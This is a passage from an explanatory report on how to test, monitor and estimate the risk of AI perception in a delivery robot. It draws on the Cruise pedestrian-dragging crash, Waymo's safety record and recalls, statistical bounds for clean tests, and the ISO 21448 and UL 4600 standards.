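Adaptation can also go wrong less visibly. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one method five times on the same kind of blurred image, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was almost identical each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 per cent. Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would have given the second-worst accuracy, 34.6 per cent.

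### Checking updates against labelled cases

After each update, the company can run the new version on a fixed set of labelled reference cases and restore the previous version if the new one misses a worker that the old one found. The updates must never use these cases. At hospital 5, even a few dozen labelled tumour images would have exposed the collapse at once.

For the robot, the set should come from staged scenes recorded with the new camera, including the hard cases from the earlier tests, such as a worker in a freezer suit, an empty vest and a heating pipe. Colour images alone aren't enough, since an updated model might still handle them correctly while failing on thermal ones. The set can't reveal errors on kinds of cases it doesn't include.

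*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses 1,000 labelled cases from the original conditions to estimate a model's errors on new, unlabelled data. The monitor finds the level of uncertainty that best separates the model's right and wrong answers on the labelled cases, then counts the new images whose uncertainty exceeds that level. It has to reset the level after each model update because methods such as Tent reduce uncertainty even when the answers don't improve. It raises an alarm when a cautious estimate of the average error since the start exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance. In one test, the researchers deliberately made a model give the same answer to everything, and the monitor detected the failure.

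The monitor depends on uncertainty still separating right from wrong answers well enough on the new data, and only labels from that data can confirm that it does. For methods that adapt only the network's last layer, uncertainty failed to trigger the alarm under a severe change, so the researchers had to use a different measure.

Averaging also delays the alarm. Suppose the original error was 10 per cent, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the robot has processed 1,000 batches at the original error when a fault raises the error to 50 per cent. Even if every error is known exactly, the average takes another 143 batches to pass 15 per cent. The company should therefore restart the average whenever it changes a sensor.

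### Detecting unfamiliar input and asking for help

The robot can also raise an alarm about a single image when its answer is uncertain or the image differs from its training data, but neither signal reliably reveals a shifted reference. Suppose the robot gives a heating pipe a 97 per cent probability of being a person and gives a worker in a freezer suit 2 per cent. The entropies are 0.13 and 0.10, far below the 0.67 for a 60 per cent probability, so both wrong answers look certain. The images may also look familiar, because the robot passes the pipe every night and the suit is as cold as the wall behind it. To catch this error, the company needs evidence from outside the detector, such as a labelled case, another sensor or a worker's report.

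Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could ask for help before it pursued the wrong goal. The agent had learned a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far right. In the test levels the coin lay elsewhere, and the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. A second agent, the mentor, had been trained on the test levels and chose the next move whenever the first agent asked. The first agent asked when its uncertainty about its next move exceeded a threshold based on the training levels.

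Help improved the agent's results over 1,000 levels, even when it seldom asked. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking equally often at random moments worked significantly better, probably because more of the help came early. The researchers also tried a detector of unfamiliar input, applied either to the game's image or to the agent's internal representation of it. The detector did only about as well as asking at random.

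To find out why, they trained a separate program on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Given the game's image, it asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the agent's internal representation, it asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, no alarm based on that state could have detected the coin.

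The delivery robot's alarm should therefore use a separate encoder, not just the representation that controls its driving. The robot may not always ask for help when it needs it, so the company could also have a person review a random sample of scenes, including ones in which the robot was confident.

### Comparing sensors and following objects

If the robot keeps both cameras, it can check whether they agree. When only one camera detects a worker, the robot should brake before investigating, although this means more unnecessary stops. It should compare the views using calibrated positions rather than by asking a vision-language model whether they conflict, since the models that Suhas and colleagues tested on this question did little better than guessing.

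Agreement is weaker evidence when the sensors can fail for the same reason. Suppose each camera misses 1 per cent of workers. If the misses are independent, both cameras miss the same worker once in 10,000 cases. But if half of each camera's misses come from a shared cause, such as mud over both lenses, both miss the worker about once in 200 cases. Both may also make the same mistake about a worker on the ground if engineers trained the thermal encoder to copy the colour encoder.

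Tracking objects over time provides another check. People don't vanish, so if a track ends in the middle of the view, the software has probably lost someone. The robot should keep treating the area around the last detection as possibly occupied, and widen that area over time. At a walking speed of 1.5 m per second, someone could be up to 6 m away after four seconds. The robot can remove parts of this area only when a sensor shows that they are empty. Uber's software in Tempe lacked this kind of continuity. However, tracking can't help with a worker the robot never detected, and it can preserve a false detection as easily as a true one.

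### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes on the company's behalf. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from Exponent's findings.

The Cruise car began tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her. She crossed its lane against a pedestrian signal and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car's tracking became intermittent about two seconds before it hit her, and it last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. It began to brake for an unidentified obstacle, which its software treated as a possible person, but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over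 her with a front wheel.

Cruise called this first impact unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's finding that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

She was now lying down and partly under the car. According to Carrier Management, much of her body apart from her legs was out of the lidar's view. The software also misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed to this, because the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

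A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because her legs made a wheel slip, which triggered its response to impaired movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent found no fault in the sensors, and nobody had changed them. But they had a clear view of the woman upright at first and later detected only her legs at the side of the car, which amounts to a large viewpoint shift. Several checks could have kept her represented in the software even if it couldn't recognise her from her legs.

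| Evidence available to the car | Check that could have used it |
|---|---|
| It had tracked a pedestrian until just before impact | Keep her track open until a sensor shows where she went |
| It had braked for an obstacle that might be a person | Apply the same assumption before moving off |
| The lidar couldn't see close to or under the car | Treat that space as unknown, not empty |
| The side camera showed legs | Compare the camera with the lidar near her last known position |
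| A wheel slipped after a collision | Treat the resistance as a possible trapped person |
| Remote staff connected within five seconds | Stay still until they have assessed the scene |

The most dependable checks would have been to keep the woman's track open and to wait for the staff, since neither required the software to recognise legs. The staff could see and hear the collision on a slightly delayed video, but they could help only if the car waited for their answer, and it was already pulling over when they connected.

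### When to stop and when to move

If the robot is merely unsure whether a shape ahead is a person, it can slow down, take another look or ask. After a collision, it should normally stay where it is. Koopman recommends that an automated vehicle not move until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it.

The manoeuvre that dragged the woman was a safety measure, meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that this industry term means only a stable stopped state, not the lowest possible risk. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged designers to make cars move aside quickly, but considers a short wait for remote help justified after a collision. At the end of the accident, a tyre was resting on at least one of the woman's legs, yet the emergency crew asked the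 remote staff to keep the car in place until the crew could free her.

Stopping can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance, so the robot has to compare the risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it detects an unexplained bump and the chance that someone is underneath is 5 per cent. With the earlier penalty of 1,000 for an injury, moving off has an expected penalty of 50. In a quiet aisle, where waiting has a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to an injury, staying has an expected penalty of 1, so the robot should stay. On a crossing with a train approaching, that chance might be 50 per cent and the expected penalty 500, so the robot should move, slowly if time allows.

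The 5 per cent estimate must take account of the bump and any recently lost track. If the robot used only its current person detector, a detector failure might bring the estimate close to zero, and the robot would drive off in the aisle too. The company can make such choices rarer by listing in advance the places where the robot must not stop, and letting it enter one only when it can see enough clear space on the far side.

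## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

The company's tests and monitors produce separate percentages, such as the share of workers the thermal detector misses and the share of failures an alarm catches. An assessor deciding whether the robots may run at night needs to know how often they will fail to protect someone. That depends on all these percentages and on how often the robots receive unusual input.

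### A worked estimate

In this invented example, the company runs a large fleet whose robots encounter people 10,000 times a day. Two per cent of the encounters, or 200, come under shifted input. Recognition fails in 5 per cent of these, or 10. In the other 190 the robot recognises the person, but in 10 per cent of them, or 19, recognition does not trigger the goal. Monitoring catches 80 per cent of the 29 failures in time, which leaves about 6 uncaught failures a day.

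The general formula is

remaining failures = N × q × [r + (1 − r) × g] × (1 − m)

where N is the number of encounters, q the share under shifted input, r the rate of missed recognition, g the rate at which the goal isn't triggered after correct recognition, and m the share of failures that monitoring catches. Shifted reference and changed weighting would need terms of their own. So would the 9,800 encounters under ordinary input. If the robots fail in 0.1 per cent of those and monitoring works equally well there, they add about 2 more a day.

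Most of the remaining failures won't injure anyone, because the person is out of the robot's path or steps aside. If one in 1,000 leads to an injury, 5.8 failures a day would injure about two people a year. The assessor should keep this injury rate separate, since it depends on the robots' speed and the workers' alertness, which the recognition tests don't measure.

### Which measurement matters most

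The table shows what happens to the estimate when the company halves one source of failure at a time.

| Change | Failures a day | Left after monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 5.8 |
| Shifted input in 1% of encounters | 14.5 | 2.9 |
| Recognition fails in 2.5% | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Goal not triggered in 5% | 19.5 | 3.9 |
| Monitoring catches 90% | 29 | 2.9 |

Better recognition helps least here. Even a perfect detector would leave 4 failures a day, because the ten extra people it recognised would face the same 10 per cent chance that the goal doesn't respond. The order could change with other inputs, so the assessor should redo the table for each robot.

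The uncertainty in each number also affects the final estimate. Suppose the 5 per cent comes from 15 misses in 300 independent trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from about 3 to 8 per cent, and the final estimate from 5.1 to 6.9 failures a day. The company can test monitoring only on failures, which are scarcer than trials. If monitoring caught 24 of 30 staged failures, the interval for m runs from about 63 to 90 per cent, and the final estimate from about 3 to 11 failures a day. The company should therefore use the next round of testing to stage more failures for the monitor.

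### When failures share a cause

The formula is correct if m is the share of these particular failures that monitoring catches. The estimate can be badly wrong if the assessor instead measures m over a typical mix of nights.

This example covers only the recognition failures and again uses invented numbers. On nine nights in ten, the robots miss 2 per cent of the people they meet under shifted input, and the monitor, which uses the same camera, would overlook 15 per cent of failures. On the tenth night, rain on the lenses raises these rates to 32 and 65 per cent. The averages over all nights are 5 and 20 per cent. With 200 such meetings a night, multiplying the averages gives 200 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 2 uncaught failures a night. The true average is 4.7, with 0.6 on a dry night and about 42 on a wet one.

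The assessor can fix this by calculating the risk for each condition separately and then adding up the results. This also shows the risk on wet nights alone, so the company can keep the robots indoors when it rains.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the company repairs the robot, repeats the test and finds no failures in 300 independent trials. If the robot's true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n such trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 0.049. A robot that fails more than about 1 per cent of the time would therefore pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time, so 1 per cent is called the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For any large number n of trials without a failure, this bound is roughly 3/n.

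A rate of 1 per cent would still mean 2 failures in the day's 200 encounters under shifted input, before accounting for monitoring. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

The bound holds only if the trials are a fair sample of what the robots will meet. A test with no rainy nights puts no bound on failures in the rain. The trials must also use scenes that the engineers did not use to repair the robot.

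### Why near-copies are not separate trials

Trials are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Video frames of one scene aren't independent. If the robot finds the worker in one frame, it will probably find the same worker in the next, so the second success adds little evidence.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials:

effective n = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

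Here k is the number of trials from each scene, and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 for independent results to 1 for results that are always the same. Suppose the 300 clean trials are 30 frames from each of ten staged scenes. If ρ is 0.2, they give as much information as about 44 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to between 6 and 7 per cent. If ρ is 1, they give only as much information as ten trials, and the bound is 26 per cent.

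A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because every result is the same. The assessor should therefore count scenes rather than frames, unless earlier tests with some failures have shown that ρ is low.

### Average accuracy and consistency

Repeated trials on similar scenes still help show whether a model is right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 families of questions, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as names or the layout of the picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

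The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure the same five models averaged 86 per cent.

One unreliable question can greatly lower a model's consistency score. Suppose a model answers one question in a family of four correctly five times out of six and the other three correctly every time. Its average accuracy on the family is 96 per cent. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of its six answers to the unreliable question avoid the wrong one, so its consistency score is 33 per cent. Small differences in accuracy between models also become larger differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

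The relevant error rate depends on how the robot uses its answers. If one detection in several frames is enough to make it brake, an occasional miss does little harm, and the danger is to people it misses in every frame. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2 per cent of single tries and would have been wrong on all four of a set of four tries 2.1 per cent of the time, so asking it again would hardly have helped. The weaker GPT-6 Luna would have gained more from repetition, since it was wrong on 25.2 per cent of single tries and on all four 14.6 per cent of the time. An assessor should see both error rates for the robot before counting repeated looks as a reduction in risk.

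Testing variants revealed failures that a single version of each question would often have missed. For the top 12 models, in 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly all six times. The correlation within families, ρ, was only 0.09 to 0.20, so by the formula above, the 544 questions were worth at least 340 independent ones. Variants that rearrange a scene are much less alike than consecutive video frames, so the company gets more evidence from moving the worker and the cartons than from filming for longer.

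Different models often failed the same variant. In one family of spatial reasoning variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The models came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so buying the monitor from another supplier doesn't make its errors independent of the robot's.

Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks. The best nine models scored 83 to 97 per cent for consistency on text-only families and 64 to 89 per cent on families with images, but the questions in the two groups weren't matched, so the difference doesn't measure a modality gap.

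None of these failure rates can be used as r in the risk calculation, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. That makes the benchmark harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. The company can still copy the method by running each matched pair several times, with variants, and reporting both the average and the consistency.

### What a field record shows

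A field record avoids the problem of choosing realistic scenes, since the vehicles meet whatever is on the road. The largest such record for driverless cars is from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were involved in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, 93 per cent fewer than the expected total of about 93.

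The figure for human drivers is less certain than Waymo's because it includes an estimate of crashes that nobody reported to the police. But an outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, reached a similar conclusion. It counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles.

The rule for clean tests also applies to driving records with no serious-injury crashes. Waymo's cars had none in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so the 95 per cent upper bound is 3/67.1, or 0.045 per million miles. Human drivers there have 0.15 such crashes per million miles, so the record is good evidence that the cars do better. In Atlanta the cars also had none, but they drove only 8.6 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.35 and the human rate is 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone doesn't establish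 that the cars are safer.

Waymo lists other limits of the comparison. It covers only surface streets, because the cars have driven too few freeway miles, and it can't yet be used to assess deaths separately. It also combines data from many versions of the software.

Over the same months, some of the cars drove onto closed roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes one car on 11 April and five on 19 April that drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to the report, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The second cause is a fault in weighting rather than recognition, though the report doesn't establish that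 a change of input caused it. An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerned a third kind of fault, in which a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop.

Waymo updated its software for construction zones in the second half of June, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026), and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways elsewhere too. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing.

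Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the regulator is examining why the cars kept passing stopped buses, and most of the incidents came after an update that should have prevented them. An assessor shouldn't set a failure rate to zero just because the company has released a fix.

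The crash record and the closure incidents don't contradict each other. The record leaves out freeways, and the incidents injured nobody, so they wouldn't have counted anyway. Even on roads the record covers, a rare danger could have little effect on the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mile in 10,000 is driven through a closure and that the cars have injury crashes there at 100 times their usual rate. Over 271.3 million miles, this would produce about 2 crashes out of a total of about 182. A good average record therefore shows that common situations are safe and that rare ones haven't yet done much harm in total, but not that the vehicle can handle any particular rare input.

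The incidents don't provide a failure rate either, because the reports omit the number of closures the cars handled correctly. The incidents also came in clusters, five cars on one day and seven on another, probably because cars with the same software were meeting similar closures. An assessor might count the seven cars as a single failure to estimate how often a closure defeats the software, but would count all seven to estimate the harm, since each could have hit a construction worker. A fleet of delivery robots with identical software would also fail together.

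### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo uses its crash record only afterwards, to check that argument. Two standards for automated vehicles describe this kind of work.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. For example, a working thermal camera and a working detector might together miss a worker in a freezer suit. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 requires developers to look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that lead to dangerous behaviour. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous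 and whether the developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones until there is good evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, and keep watching for new hazards after release.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, is about the safety case itself. Developers must state their claims, support them with arguments and evidence, and show that they have considered long lists of possible hazards and mistakes. An independent assessor then checks the result. The standard prescribes no particular test or pass mark, but it does require safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in operation to reveal when an assumption in the safety case is no longer true.

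A delivery robot on private land may fall outside both standards, but the company can still work this way. In the invented example, the company would claim in its safety case that no more than about 6 failures a day get past monitoring, assuming that 2 per cent of encounters involve shifted input. It can count these encounters every day. If a hard winter raises the share to 4 per cent, the estimate doubles to 11.6 failures a day, even though neither the detector nor the monitor has got worse. The company should decide beforehand at what share, perhaps 3 per cent, the robots must slow down until someone has reviewed the estimate.
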